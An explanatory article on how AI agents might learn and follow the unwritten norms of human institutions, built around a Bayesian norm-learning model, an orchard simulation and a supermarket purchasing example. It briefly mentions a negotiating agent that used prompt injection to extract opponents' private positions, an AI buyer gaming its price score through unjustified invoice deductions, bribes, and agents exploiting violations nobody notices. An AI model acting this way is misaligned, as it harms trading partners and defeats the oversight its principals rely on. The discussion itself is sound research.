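# Shared norms and AI agents in human institutions: how newcomers learn the rules and when the rules hold

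## What does it mean for an AI agent to take part in a human institution?

Social norms are the standards of behaviour that members of a group expect one another to follow, whether or not anyone has written them down. Research on norm learning in artificial intelligence concerns how a machine that joins a group can learn the group's norms, and what would make it follow them. The subject draws on game theory, law, economics and cognitive science. It now matters in practice because companies give AI agents work that people used to do. An AI agent is a system that takes a general instruction, makes a plan and acts on it without asking at each step. According to *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026), from the trade news site PYMNTS, Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already run agents that negotiate with suppliers and close binding deals in volumes no human team could manage.

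People new to a workplace or a market manage without a full list of its rules. They assume that rules exist, watch what others do and notice what others object to. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) proposed building AI agents that also assume rules exist. Whether such an agent would be a dependable member of a human institution depends on what membership involves, most of which can be seen in a single office job.

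### A purchasing agent's day

Suppose a large British supermarket puts an AI agent in charge of choosing suppliers and instructs it to weigh price, quality and each supplier's record of keeping its contracts. There are thousands of suppliers and hundreds of products, so nobody can review every decision.

Some of the rules an agent meets are written down. Under the *Groceries Supply Code of Practice*, a retailer must deal with its suppliers "fairly and lawfully". The Groceries Code Adjudicator's *Code Confident pack* (2026) lists what this covers: paying on time, giving notice before changing a supply agreement, compensating suppliers for forecasting errors, and not charging them for wastage or shrinkage (stock that goes missing). A retailer that drops a supplier must follow a particular process. Human supermarket buyers must have regular training on the code, and the adjudicator can investigate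 suspected breaches, according to Retail Insight Network's *UK watchdog releases guide for businesses selling to supermarkets*.

In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Gillian Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell invented harder cases for an AI agent that deals with a retailer's suppliers. An elected official writes to urge the retailer to drop a supplier who opposed the official's re-election. People on social media accuse a long-standing supplier of not paying its taxes. Another supplier has won a small-claims judgment against the retailer over old bills and wants its money before it delivers again. A prospective supplier's salesperson sends emails with negative remarks about a racial group or, in another version, a political party. A supplier that delivered late offers to make up for it with, depending on the version, a lower price, a false report to a regulator about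 the retailer's competitor, or a transfer to the agent's own crypto wallet.

The lower price is ordinary business and the transfer is a bribe. Price, quality and reliability don't determine how a buyer should respond to the salesperson's emails. According to the essay, one community might want buyers to ignore a salesperson's opinions on free-speech grounds, while another might expect buyers to take their business elsewhere.

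### The terms

A norm sorts behaviour into permitted and not permitted, and most members of the group expect each other to follow it. A written rule is a text that somebody with authority has issued. The two often overlap, but not always. If every supermarket paid late and nobody minded, prompt payment would still be a rule on paper, but it would no longer be a norm. Many norms are unwritten, and some also have no evident purpose. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of dress codes and greeting rituals, which groups enforce vigorously although nobody's welfare directly depends on them.

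A sanction is any response that leaves someone worse off for breaking a rule, from a fine to a cold reply. Wynn and colleagues stress that everyday sanctions carry little information, because people go silent, keep away or stop cooperating, and seldom say which rule they have in mind. For example, a supplier that feels ill-treated by a purchasing agent may offer its best stock to somebody else. The agent then sees a slightly worse offer, and must recognize this as a sanction before it can ask what the sanction was for.

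An institution is a lasting arrangement of roles, norms and written rules that structures how people deal with one another, such as a court, a market or a buying department. In *Alignment is social*, a talk to AI safety researchers, Hadfield (2025) also includes the informal conversations through which a group settles what is acceptable, such as colleagues discussing whether it was all right to leave the milk out in the kitchen. This broad definition is sensible here because a newcomer who reads only the handbook will miss much of what the group enforces.

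Normative competence is the ability to work out from others' behaviour and sanctions what a group permits, and to act accordingly. Normative compliance means keeping to the group's norms even where a violation would probably go unpunished. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay defines a measure for each. An agent is competent to within ε (a small number) if its results across a range of communities with different rules, counting sanctions as losses, come within ε of what an agent that knew the rules from the start would achieve. If the only way to discover some rule is to break it and be punished, ε cannot reach zero. The essay measures compliance by "sanction regret", the number of punishable actions an agent takes beyond those it would take by following the group's established pattern of conduct, with later actions counting for less. Violations count whether or not anybody notices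 them, so an agent that takes bribes and never gets caught could score well on competence while its sanction regret keeps rising.

Much of the formal work uses a model called a Markov game, which can be illustrated by an orchard that several people share. At each moment, the orchard is in some state, which includes where everyone stands, how many apples hang in each place and how dirty the nearby river is. Everyone chooses an action, such as walking, eating or cleaning the river. Their actions and chance together determine the next state, and each person collects their own reward. Then everyone chooses again. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan simulated an orchard of this kind, in which apples grow back faster where more apples remain nearby and more slowly as the river gets dirtier. Cleaning takes effort from the cleaner but benefits everyone, so an agent that considers only its next apple will strip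 the trees and leave the cleaning to others.

A norm such as "do not empty the orchard" forbids something an agent can still do, just as the supermarket's agent can still pay late. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) bases its test for AI newcomers on this difference between what is possible and what is permitted. In its simulated cafés and shops, a forbidden move always succeeds, and a public sanction follows. An agent that learns only how its environment works will therefore never learn the norms. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan add norms to the game by giving each agent beliefs about which norms everyone follows and a penalty for breaking them.

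### Why nobody can write all the rules in beforehand

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argued in 2019 that putting norms into an agent's instructions will always fall short as an alternative to having the agent learn them. They drew on the economics of contracts, which has long treated gaps in an employer's agreement with an employee as unavoidable. Nobody can foresee every situation the employee will face, and even when someone does, the best response may be impossible to determine in advance. Some of what the employer cares about is also very hard to express in a contract, or in the reward that trains a machine.

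An AI agent that optimises hard for its stated criteria will tend to take resources away from whatever the criteria leave out. For example, an AI buyer scored on price can easily improve its score by making unexplained deductions from suppliers' invoices.

People do less of this because they fill the gaps from outside the contract. Hadfield gives the example of a robot and a human worker who both earn a reward for each box they carry across a room. One day a vase stands in the usual path. The robot's training didn't cover vases, so it knocks the vase over. The worker has the same deal, a dollar a box, but walks around the vase after imagining that the employer might otherwise dock the worker's pay for the damage or fire the worker, and that word would get around. In effect, the worker has read into the contract an extra term supplied by law and custom.

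Giving the agent the law and the customs as well does not fully solve the problem, because these have gaps of their own. A buyer can know the phrase "fairly and lawfully" and still be unsure whether to settle a disputed invoice before the next delivery. A rule has to be general if it is to apply to everyone and to last, and general wording leaves particular cases open. New kinds of conduct also keep appearing. PYMNTS describes a contest that Jared Curhan, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues ran with more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents. One of the high performers used prompt injection, which means planting instructions in the text that the other agent reads, to make its opponents reveal their private negotiating positions. Commerce has old and fairly detailed customs about bluffing, but they seem unlikely to settle whether this tactic is acceptable.

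Language models have read more about human norms than any person ever will, and they can probably fill many of the gaps from memory. A current model hardly needs to be told that a payment to its own wallet is a bribe. But Wynn and colleagues argue that norms differ too much between groups, and change too fast, for training data to keep up. Hadfield, asked a similar question after the talk, gave mask-wearing during the COVID pandemic as an example of how quickly accepted behaviour can change. This answer is strong for local and fast-changing norms but rather weak for broad ones, which human newcomers also bring with them from elsewhere. A purchasing agent needs both kinds. Training can teach it that bribery is wrong, but it will mostly have to learn on the job how its particular trade handles disputed invoices this year.

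### The hypothesis and its three claims

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan propose that an agent learn on the job by assuming that the people around it share one set of norms and that most of them comply with it while pursuing their own desires. The agent does not know what the norms are. When someone in the orchard walks past ripe apples that they would plainly like to eat, the agent has evidence of a norm, and it can combine such evidence from everyone it watches. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan expect that, under this assumption, a newcomer to a group with settled norms should learn them fast, and a group whose members start out with different beliefs about the norms should converge on a common set. Once enough members follow the same norms, the norms should sustain themselves, because each new entrant can learn them by watching the others.

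These claims need separate evidence. The supermarket's agent most needs to learn fast, since it joins a trade whose customs are already in place, and one can test this with a single newcomer. Convergence matters more where AI agents deal mainly with each other and no custom exists yet, as with the prompt injections. It doesn't guarantee a good norm, because a group can agree on a pointless or harmful one. The most ambitious claim is that norms sustain themselves over time as members come and go, and Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan make it only for groups in which compliance is already high.

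### Knowing the norms and wanting to follow them

All of these claims also assume that an agent which has learned a norm will act on it. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan separate the "epistemic" side of norm learning, finding out what the rules are, from the "motivational" side, and say they studied only the first. In their experiments, they built in the motive by giving each agent's objective a penalty for breaking a norm it believed in. They consider motivation a smaller problem for machines than for people, since designers can often give a machine an objective or training that favors compliance. The claims above depend heavily on how often designers succeed. In people, the two sides tend to occur together. *I Know I Should*, a work on normative competence in humans and machines, says in its abstract that a person senses the appropriate thing to do and cares enough to do it. Nothing guarantees that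 software which learns a norm will also be motivated to follow it.

Experiments can separate learning a norm from following it. Li and colleagues placed GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from OpenAI, in communities with an arbitrary hidden norm. When the model had to learn the norm from other agents' behaviour and from sanctions, it completed its task without a violation 44.0% of the time. When the researchers told it the norm, it did so 90.7% of the time. Most of the difficulty was therefore in learning the norm. But the model had little reason to break a norm it knew, since doing so would only have shortened its walk across the room. The higher figure is good evidence that the model can follow an odd rule on request, but only weak evidence about how it would behave with a lot of money at stake.

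An agent that is good at reading norms but indifferent to them may be more dangerous than one with the opposite defect, because it can tell which violations nobody will notice. This is why Hadfield and her co-authors treat compliance as a separate requirement. They draw on Adam Smith, who held that a moral person tries to avoid deserving blame, even when no one would blame them.

An agent is a stable participant in an institution if it learns the rules, follows them even when tempted to break them, and does not weaken them for others. The last condition is the least obvious. Suppose a supplier routinely ignores court orders. Human buyers who hear of it take their business elsewhere, and the risk of losing customers gives other suppliers a reason to obey the courts. An AI buyer that compares only price, quality and reliability keeps ordering. It has not defied a court itself, but if such agents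 replace human buyers on a large scale, the supplier loses nothing by ignoring the courts and the incentive to obey disappears. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), a paper on aligning AI and institutions together, raises a similar worry about agents that take over human roles and strain norms until they break.

The essay concludes that AI agents should join in the sanctioning, for example by refusing to deal with firms that flout the law. But they should stay out of partisan politics, so an agent should not press its trading partners to drop a political party. Hadfield was less definite in the talk a year earlier, when she asked the audience, as an open question, whether people want AI agents to boycott a company that has discriminated in its hiring.

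## How does assuming that norms are shared let a newcomer learn them?

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan turned the shared-norm assumption into a computational model they call a norm-augmented Markov game, which adds beliefs about norms and penalties for violating them to the orchard game. A newcomer starts out doubtful about each norm and revises its beliefs as it watches the others.

### A norm as a yes-or-no test

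In the model, a norm is a function, written ν (the Greek letter nu), that takes an agent's history and returns 0 if the agent has complied or 1 if it has violated the norm. The function needs the history because some norms involve deadlines, and a farmer's current action alone doesn't show whether the farmer is late in paying the cleaner. Because the function returns only 0 or 1, a vague norm such as "don't be greedy" has to be restated with a number before the model can include it.

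Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan write a prohibition as a pair, ⟨Prohib, Post⟩, which names an action and the result that makes it wrong. This is the norm against taking other people's apples:

$$\text{Prohib} = \text{Move}(m, c), \qquad \text{Post} = \text{Apl}(c) \wedge \text{Foreign}(c)$$

Here *m* is an agent and *c* is a cell on the map. The agent breaks the norm by moving onto a cell that holds an apple (Apl) and lies in someone else's territory (Foreign). Markings on the ground show whose territory is whose but don't block movement.

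An obligation has three parts, ⟨Pre, Post, τ⟩: a trigger, a result to bring about, and a deadline in time steps. The cleaner's duty looks like this:

$$\text{Pre} = (\text{Dirt}(r) > 0.3 \wedge \text{Look}(m) = C), \qquad \text{Post} = \text{Cleaned}(m, r), \qquad \tau = 20$$

Under one norm, an agent that looks like a cleaner must clean the river within 20 steps when it is more than 30% polluted. The whole group shares this norm, but it requires action only from agents that look like cleaners. A shared set of norms can therefore give different people different duties, as in most workplaces.

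The newcomer in the simulation had 68 candidate norms to choose from, of which 31 were prohibitions and 37 were obligations. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan generated them by combining conditions and numerical thresholds, so the list contains many near-duplicates (clean the river at 30% dirt, at 35%, at 40%) and some norms that no real group would want, such as never moving while facing north.

### Beliefs about norms and the cost of breaking them

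At the start, an agent *i* gives each candidate norm a probability. It is estimating whether the group as a whole will comply at least 1 − ε of the time, where ε is a small allowance for violations:

$$P_i^0(\nu) = P_i\left(\frac{1}{HM}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\bigl(1-\nu(h_j^t)\bigr) \ \ge\ 1-\epsilon\right)$$

*M* is the number of agents, *H* is the number of steps in the game, and *h* with its two indices is the history of agent *j* up to step *t*. The term 1 − ν equals 1 when an agent complies, so the double sum divided by *HM* is the group's compliance rate. For example, four agents and 300 steps make 1,200 checks, and with a 5% allowance the norm is in force if violations occur in at most 60 of them. The prior for a set of norms is the product of the priors for its members, so at the outset, believing in one norm makes no other norm more or less likely.

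This definition covers any regularity in what people do, so it is looser than the everyday idea of a norm as a standard that people expect of one another. If everyone in an office drank coffee at ten o'clock, that would count as a norm, even if nobody would mind a colleague drinking tea. The model begins to separate norms from habits only at the learning stage, where behaviour is stronger evidence of a norm if people give something up to follow it.

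The agent's beliefs affect what it does through a modified reward:

$$R'_i(h) = R_i(s, a, s') - \sum_{N} \Bigl[\, P_i(N \mid h) \sum_{\nu \in N} C_i(\nu)\,\nu(h) \Bigr]$$

The first term on the right is the ordinary reward for taking action *a* in state *s* and ending up in state *s′*. The inner sum adds up the violation costs *C* of the norms that the agent has broken. The outer sum runs over every possible set of norms *N* and weights each by how strongly the agent believes in it. Suppose an apple is worth 1, taking it from a neighbour carries a violation cost of 1, and the agent is 60% sure that a norm forbids this. Taking the apple is then worth 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, so the agent will still take it. The agent imposes this cost on itself, so it counts just as much when no one is watching.

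Shared beliefs also help agents coordinate. If a cleaner and a farmer both believe that cleaners clean and farmers pay, each can plan around the other without communicating. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan therefore call the prior a "correlating device". They call the result a normative equilibrium when everyone holds the same beliefs, nearly always complies and has no incentive to deviate.

### Acting on norms that may not exist

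Even an agent that is certain of the norms has a hard planning problem, because an obligation can take many steps to fulfil. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan simplify it by giving the agent two modes. In the normal mode the agent looks for apples. It counts the cost of breaking prohibitions and ignores obligations altogether. It scores each available action with a *Q*-value, which is the reward it expects right away plus the value of the situation it expects to be in afterwards:

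$$Q(s, a) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a)\,\bigl[R(s, a, s') + \gamma V(s')\bigr]$$

*T* is the probability that the action leads to state *s′*, and *V* is the *Q*-value of the best action available there. The discount factor γ is 0.9, so a reward one step later counts for nine-tenths as much, and an apple ten steps away counts for about a third. Computing these values for every possible state of the orchard would take far too long, so every second step the agent simulates up to 20 steps ahead and improves its estimates for the states it is likely to reach.

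When an obligation's trigger condition becomes true, the agent switches to treating the required result as its goal. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, each action subtracts 0.01, and prohibitions still apply. Apples earn no reward until the agent reaches the goal. If several obligations come up, the agent works through them in the order they arose.

This arrangement takes little computation, but the agent never anticipates an obligation. A human farmer who knew that the cleaner's pay would soon be due might stay close by, whereas the simulated farmer leaves to look for apples and turns back only when the duty is triggered.

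The description so far assumes that the agent knows the norms. If it is unsure of them, the modified reward would require it to average over every possible set of norms, so Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan use two shortcuts. Under thresholding, the agent follows a norm only once it is at least 95% confident that the norm holds. Under sampling, it draws a set of norms at random according to its beliefs, follows that set for 10 or 15 steps and then draws again. An agent that gives a norm a 30% chance will follow it in about three out of ten of these stretches. Sampling makes behaviour more erratic, but it lets agents try out norms they are unsure of.

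Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest that thresholding may suit situations in which violations are costly. That seems right only if the threshold is low, because a newcomer that waits for 95% certainty will break the norm freely while it learns. Their reward formula implies that it should comply as soon as its belief in the norm, multiplied by the violation cost, exceeds what it would gain from the violation. If the violation cost is ten times the gain, a belief of just over 10% is enough. But a newcomer that obeyed every candidate norm just in case would never move, because the list includes norms against moving while facing north, east, south and west.

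### Learning from what others do

The newcomer learns by Bayes' rule. Its belief in a set of norms grows or shrinks according to how well that set predicted what the others just did:

$$P_i^{t+1}(N \mid h, s, a_{-i}) \ \propto\ \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid h, s, N)\; P_i^t(N)$$

The last term is the old belief. The term before it is the probability that the other agents (subscript −*i*) would have acted as they did if the norms *N* were in force.

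To find that probability, the newcomer runs its own planner on the others' behalf. It works out how good each action would be for a neighbour if the norm held, and it assumes that the neighbour chooses better actions more often:

$$\pi(a \mid h, s, \nu) \ \propto\ \exp\bigl(Q^{\nu}(s, a)\bigr)$$

This is a Boltzmann distribution. It allows for mistakes and for motives the newcomer doesn't know about, since an action slightly worse than the best is almost as likely as the best, while a terrible one is rare. The temperature setting, 1 in these simulations, determines how quickly the probability drops as actions get worse. Cognitive scientists call the whole procedure inverse planning because the observer reasons backward from people's actions to their causes.

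The newcomer also assumes that everyone else already knows the norms for certain. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan acknowledge that this may be false, as others may be new too. Without the assumption, the newcomer would have to infer what each neighbour believes about the norms, which depends on what that neighbour has seen other people do, and those people have beliefs of their own. Inferring even one agent's beliefs takes a lot of work. In *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025), an observer infers another agent's goal jointly with a sequence of that agent's beliefs, one for each moment. The shared-norm assumption lets the newcomer infer the norms without inferring anyone's beliefs about them. This does little harm when a single newcomer joins people who know the norms, but in a group of newcomers, each could mistake the others' guesses for knowledge.

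The newcomer also can't practically evaluate every possible set of norms, because 68 candidate norms can form 2⁶⁸ sets, or about 300 billion billion. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan therefore have it update its belief about each norm separately, as though that norm were the only one in force, which takes only 68 small calculations. This shortcut is called a mean-field approximation.

Because the shortcut updates belief in each norm separately, the newcomer can't treat norms as competing explanations. Suppose a neighbour turns back at the edge of someone else's plot, where apples are growing. Three of the candidate norms predict this: stay off any cell with an apple, stay off other people's land, and stay off cells with apples on other people's land. The newcomer's belief in all three goes up. A person who became sure of one of them would see less reason to believe the others, because one norm is enough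 to explain what the neighbour did. The newcomer's belief in a superfluous norm falls only when somebody visibly breaks it, for example by eating an apple on their own land or by crossing a neighbour's empty field.

### How many refusals does it take?

In an invented example that uses the paper's parameters, a newcomer watches people walk past apples that belong to somebody else. An apple is worth 1, the violation cost is 1 and the temperature is 1. The newcomer starts with a 5% probability that there is a norm against taking other people's apples, and will follow the norm once that probability reaches 95%. Each apple is a single chance to take it or leave it, and the choice has no later consequences.

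If there is no norm, taking the apple has a value of 1 and leaving it has a value of 0. The Boltzmann formula then gives a probability of 1/(1 + *e*), or about 0.27, that the neighbour leaves it. If the norm exists, the violation cost cancels the value of the apple, so both options are worth 0 and the probability of leaving it is 0.50. A refusal is therefore (1 + *e*)/2, or about 1.86, times as likely with the norm as without it, so each refusal multiplies the odds that the norm exists by 1.86.

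A belief of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, and 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so the odds must rise 361-fold. Five refusals bring the newcomer's belief to 54%, nine to 93%, and ten to 96%. If the newcomer also sees one theft, the odds fall by about a third, because a theft is less likely with the norm (0.50) than without it (0.73). The newcomer then needs 11 refusals to reach 95%.

It doesn't matter who refuses, so two refusals from each of five neighbours are enough. If the newcomer treated each person's restraint as particular to that person, it would need ten observations of each neighbour, fifty in all, and would still have no idea what to expect from a sixth.

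Pooling the evidence also protects the newcomer from misreading an individual. Even without a norm, a neighbour who doesn't care for apples will leave them half the time, which is exactly how the newcomer expects a norm-follower to behave. A newcomer that watched only this neighbour would become convinced of the norm after about fifty sightings on average. If the other four neighbours like apples and take them at the rate expected without a norm, their behaviour outweighs the fifth neighbour's and the newcomer's belief in the norm weakens. But pooling doesn't help if the newcomer is wrong about everybody. If the apples are sour and all five neighbours know it, the newcomer will wrongly infer a norm.

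The count of ten holds only if each apple is a real temptation and the neighbour won't get another chance to take it. If the neighbour could take the same apple one step later, leaving it now loses only a tenth of its value at the paper's discount factor. Each refusal is then very weak evidence, and the newcomer would need 115 of them.

The parameters in this example are also odd. The newcomer expects a neighbour who knows the norm to break it half the time when tempted by a single apple, although nearly everyone is supposed to follow a norm. The simulated agents are more consistent than that, since they always choose the action with the highest estimated value. If the newcomer assumed a violation cost of 3 instead of 1, it would expect about 88% compliance. Five refusals would then be enough to convince it, but one theft would cancel out one and a half refusals instead of about half of one.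 How fast a newcomer learns therefore depends partly on how strictly it assumes others comply, which it has to assume before it has seen them act.

### Earlier work on inferring norms

In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) reviews fifteen years of methods for getting software to identify norms by observation. Alcaraz points out that observers may struggle to identify prohibitions when everyone complies, because there are no violations to detect. An agent that learns by trial and error does discover prohibitions, but only after breaking them several times.

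A newcomer can infer norms from what people could have done but didn't. *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (Oren and Meneguzzi, 2020; first presented at a workshop in 2013) describes an observer that watches agents carry out tasks and compares each agent's plan with other plans that would have reached the same goal. If the other plans would have involved something the agent avoided, the observer treats it as a possible prohibition. In the basic method, the observer permanently discards that prohibition if any agent ever does the thing, so a single violation is enough to make it discard a real norm.

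*A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification* (Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2016) replaced this all-or-nothing test with odds. Its agents travel through a network of 35 points under hidden norms that require or forbid certain points. For each candidate norm, the observer tracks the odds that it exists versus there being no norms at all. Suppose there are three equally good routes to a destination and a norm forbids one of them. A compliant traveller takes each of the other two half the time instead of a third, so a trip along either one multiplies the odds by about 1.5.

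The observer in this work also learns from sanctions, which are far more informative than compliance. Cranefield and colleagues assumed that somebody notices 99% of violations, that 99% of those noticed lead to a sanction, and that agents punish each other without cause with a 1% chance at each step. Under these settings, a sanction immediately after a suspected violation multiplies the odds that the norm exists by 98, while a violation that goes unpunished divides them by about 50. A refused apple in the example above multiplies them by only 1.86. Few human groups punish so reliably, and Wynn and colleagues stress that everyday sanctions can be hard to recognise. Still, a newcomer who ignores reprimands probably loses some of its best evidence. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan left sanctions out of their experiments, although they note that their framework could include them.

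Cranefield and colleagues tested their observer by having it make travel plans based on the norms it had inferred. After watching 20 trips in a population that almost always complied, it made plans that obeyed the real norms about 65% of the time. The plan-recognition method scored zero because it inferred so many norms that it ruled out acceptable routes. The Bayesian observer is clearly better, but a company should not put an agent in charge of purchasing if it breaks a rule in about a third of its plans. *Mining International Political Norms from the GDELT Database* (2020) applies the same kind of odds calculation to real events in international politics.

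None of these methods accounts for what people want. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, added desires and introduced the central idea of the later model, that norms are common to everyone in a situation while desires belong to individuals. Evidence about norms, unlike evidence about desires, therefore adds up across people. (Tan is the Zhi-Xuan of the 2024 paper.) To test whether ordinary people reason this way, they asked 200 Americans to judge two short stories. In one, Bailey finishes a meal and leaves the tray on the table. Casey sees this and either asks Bailey to return the tray or keeps quiet. In the other, Avery drops a piece of paper in the street in front of Darcy.

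Participants became less confident that a norm existed when Bailey or Avery ignored it, and more confident again when the onlooker objected. The Bayesian model's predictions correlated with the average judgments at 0.94 for the trays and 0.93 for the litter. The litter result is better evidence, because a model with desires but no norms did equally well on the trays but reached only 0.77 on the litter. Many participants were sure from the beginning that the norms existed, so the study is better evidence of how people adjust their belief in a familiar norm than of how they learn an unfamiliar one. Tan and Ong recommend repeating it in a more alien setting.

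The model that Tan and Ong favoured allows norms to change what people want as well as what they do. The norm-augmented Markov game is simpler, because an agent's liking for apples stays fixed and a norm only adds a penalty. This difference probably matters little for predicting behaviour, since a neighbour who resists the apple and one who no longer wants it both leave it on the tree.

The assumption that the group already has norms to discover comes from theories of joint intention, which philosophers and psychologists developed to explain how people act together. Two people moving a sofa both act as though "we" are taking it somewhere and look for signs of where, rather than each reconstructing the other's private plans. *Bootstrapping an Imagined We for Cooperation*, a 2020 paper by Tang, Stacy and colleagues, applies this idea to simulated hunters, who start from random choices and still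 converge on a joint goal. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan expect norms to emerge in the same way, as agents look for a common set and act on their best guess.

In *Too many cooks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) used nearly the same mathematics to let simulated cooks work out who was doing which part of a recipe. Their results show that starting beliefs can matter a lot. Pairs of cooks that started with sensible beliefs and also learned from each other's movements finished in 35.3 steps on average. Pairs that started with the same beliefs but never updated them took 37.6, and pairs that learned but started with no idea which tasks were likely took 50.4. The newcomer in the orchard starts out much like this last group, because it gives each of the 68 candidate norms, including the absurd ones, the same 5% chance. The comparison is imperfect because the cooks shared a reward, while each agent in the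 orchard pursues its own.

Li and colleagues mention another closely related method, inverse constrained reinforcement learning, in which a learner infers hidden constraints from demonstrations by experts who obey them.

### What the newcomer must already have

Assuming that norms are shared saves the newcomer a lot of work, but the method also needs several things that are built into a simulation, including a good model of the environment and of what other people want. A neighbour's refusal to take the apple is evidence of a norm only if the newcomer knows that the neighbour could have taken it and would have liked to. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) points out more generally that an action is informative only relative to what else the person could have done, and treats finding those alternatives as a central difficulty outside the laboratory. To address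 this, it has a language model propose the parts of the model that a situation requires, and uses a structured probabilistic model for the inference.

The newcomer also needs a list of candidate norms. If the orchard's real norm were "no picking after sunset", which is not among the 68, the newcomer could watch forever without learning it, and might come to believe in whichever listed norm fit best. Cranefield and Dhiman (2021), in *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling*, replaced the fixed list with a small grammar that can generate an unlimited number of norms. Shorter and more general norms are treated as more probable before any observations. The learner begins with a random norm, repeatedly replaces part of it with something new, and tends to keep changes that explain the observations better. In a simulated task, a robot arm sorted coloured blocks under a norm that a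 block moved after a red one had gone into zone 1 had to go into zone 2, except that square blocks could go into zone 3. The learner identified this norm or an equivalent one as long as the robot disregarded it in no more than a quarter of its runs. Cranefield and Dhiman tried only one norm in this task, so it is hard to say how well the method would work on others.

Language models now make it easier to find candidate norms. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest using one to supply the newcomer's initial beliefs about norms, or to translate legal documents into formal rules. This looks practical for the supermarket's purchasing agent. A language model can list the customs a grocery trade might have about disputed invoices, and the agent can then learn by observation which of them this trade follows.

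The newcomer must also know whose norms it is observing. The model pools evidence from everyone in the game, but many norms apply only within one group. *When in Rome, do as Bayesians do* reports an experiment in which 480 adults saw examples of people breaking an unfamiliar rule and judged which groups the rule applied to. Their judgments reflected both the statistical evidence and what they already knew about social categories. The orchard's norms can capture some group differences, because a norm may mention what an agent looks like. A purchasing agent would have more difficulty if fresh-produce and packaged-goods suppliers had different customs and none of its candidate norms distinguished the two groups, because evidence from one group would keep cancelling evidence from the other.

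Full observation is probably the hardest requirement to meet. Everyone in the orchard sees every action that everyone else takes, but a purchasing agent sees its own correspondence and very little of its competitors'. If a buyer at another supermarket decides against an unfair deduction from a supplier's invoice, the supplier receives the normal payment and no outsider learns that the buyer considered the deduction. Because outsiders often can't see this kind of restraint, the agent may have to rely more on complaints or ask experienced colleagues. *Normative Testimony and Belief Functions* (2024) develops a formal theory of learning norms from what people say about them.

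## How well did such newcomers learn in simulation, and did the group gain?

In a 300-step test, the Bayesian newcomer correctly inferred about four of the five norms its neighbours followed, but it also inferred about nine that were not in force. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan ran this test in the orchard, which they built by combining apples, a river and marked territories, each from a different game in Melting Pot, DeepMind's collection of test environments for groups of agents.

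Three experienced agents (a cleaner, a farmer and an "egalitarian") were certain of five norms. Two were prohibitions, one against picking apples where few are left and the other against taking apples from someone else's territory. The other three were obligations for particular roles, including the cleaner's duty to clean the river and the farmer's duty to pay the cleaner in apples. The learner was a fourth agent that looked like an egalitarian, and it applied the 95% threshold to the 68 candidate norms.

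Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan ran each condition 13 times. They chose that number to detect large effects, so they could easily have missed small ones.

### What the learner got right and wrong

Recall is the share of real norms that the learner had adopted, and precision is the share of its adopted norms that were real. The table below shows how the averages changed with all five norms in force. The last two columns are estimates calculated from the first two measures.

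| Step | Recall | Precision | Real norms adopted | False norms adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 150 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| 225 | 0.79 | 0.34 | 4.0 | 7.7 |
| 300 | 0.83 | 0.32 | 4.2 | 8.8 |

By the end, the learner believed in about thirteen norms. Thirteen candidates picked at random would have included only one real norm on average, so it had learned a lot in a short time. It had also avoided adopting about 54 of the 63 candidates that were not in force. But longer observation didn't make it better at telling real norms from false ones. Between steps 75 and 300, it added about three real norms and seven false ones.

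The learner usually missed one real norm, the farmer's duty to pay the cleaner. Its average belief in that norm was only 0.4 after 300 steps. To pay, the farmer had to run after the cleaner and hand over apples, which was hard to do in time, so the learner often concluded that no such duty existed. A person watching would probably count the chase as evidence of the duty, because it shows that the farmer is trying to pay. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan agree that a better learner should tell an unintended failure from the absence of a norm.

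Some of the false norms came from regularities in the orchard. For example, the learner concluded that nobody may move while the river is more than 55% polluted. Regular cleaning kept the river from getting that dirty, so nobody had a chance to break the supposed rule. It is a little surprising that the learner treated this as evidence, because a ban that never applies shouldn't change how people behave. A possible explanation is that the learner expects its neighbours to plan ahead. If pollution would force them to stand still, they have an extra reason to clean the river now, so ordinary cleaning makes the ban look more likely.

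Other false norms were weaker versions of real ones. The cleaner's real duty starts at 30% pollution, but the candidate list also includes six versions that start at higher levels, up to 60%. It also contains eight variants of the territory norm that forbid taking someone else's apple only when there are few other apples around it. Anyone who obeys the two real norms also obeys all fourteen variants. Because the learner judges each norm separately, it tends to adopt the variants along with the real ones.

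Every such variant counts as an error when precision is calculated, although believing in it hardly changes what the learner does. The figure of 0.32 therefore makes the learner look worse than it was. It is hard to tell by how much, because Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan identified the causes by inspecting individual runs and did not count the false norms of each kind. In the runs with only one norm in force, precision was 0.06 and recall 0.57, which again works out at roughly nine false norms. A single real norm has fewer weaker versions to pick up, so many of the false norms probably came from the orchard itself.

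The best check would be to count the norms a learner adopts when its neighbours follow none. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan ran this condition, but precision and recall don't show how many norms the learner adopted, because both are zero when there are no real norms to find.

### Did the group gain?

To see whether norms helped the group, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan compared runs in which the experienced agents followed all five norms with runs in which they followed none. They measured the total reward of all four agents and the share of apple fields that had dried out. Apples hardly ever grow back in a dried-out field. Total reward kept climbing throughout the run only when the experienced agents followed the norms. Few fields dried out in those runs, while fields in the other runs dried out quickly.

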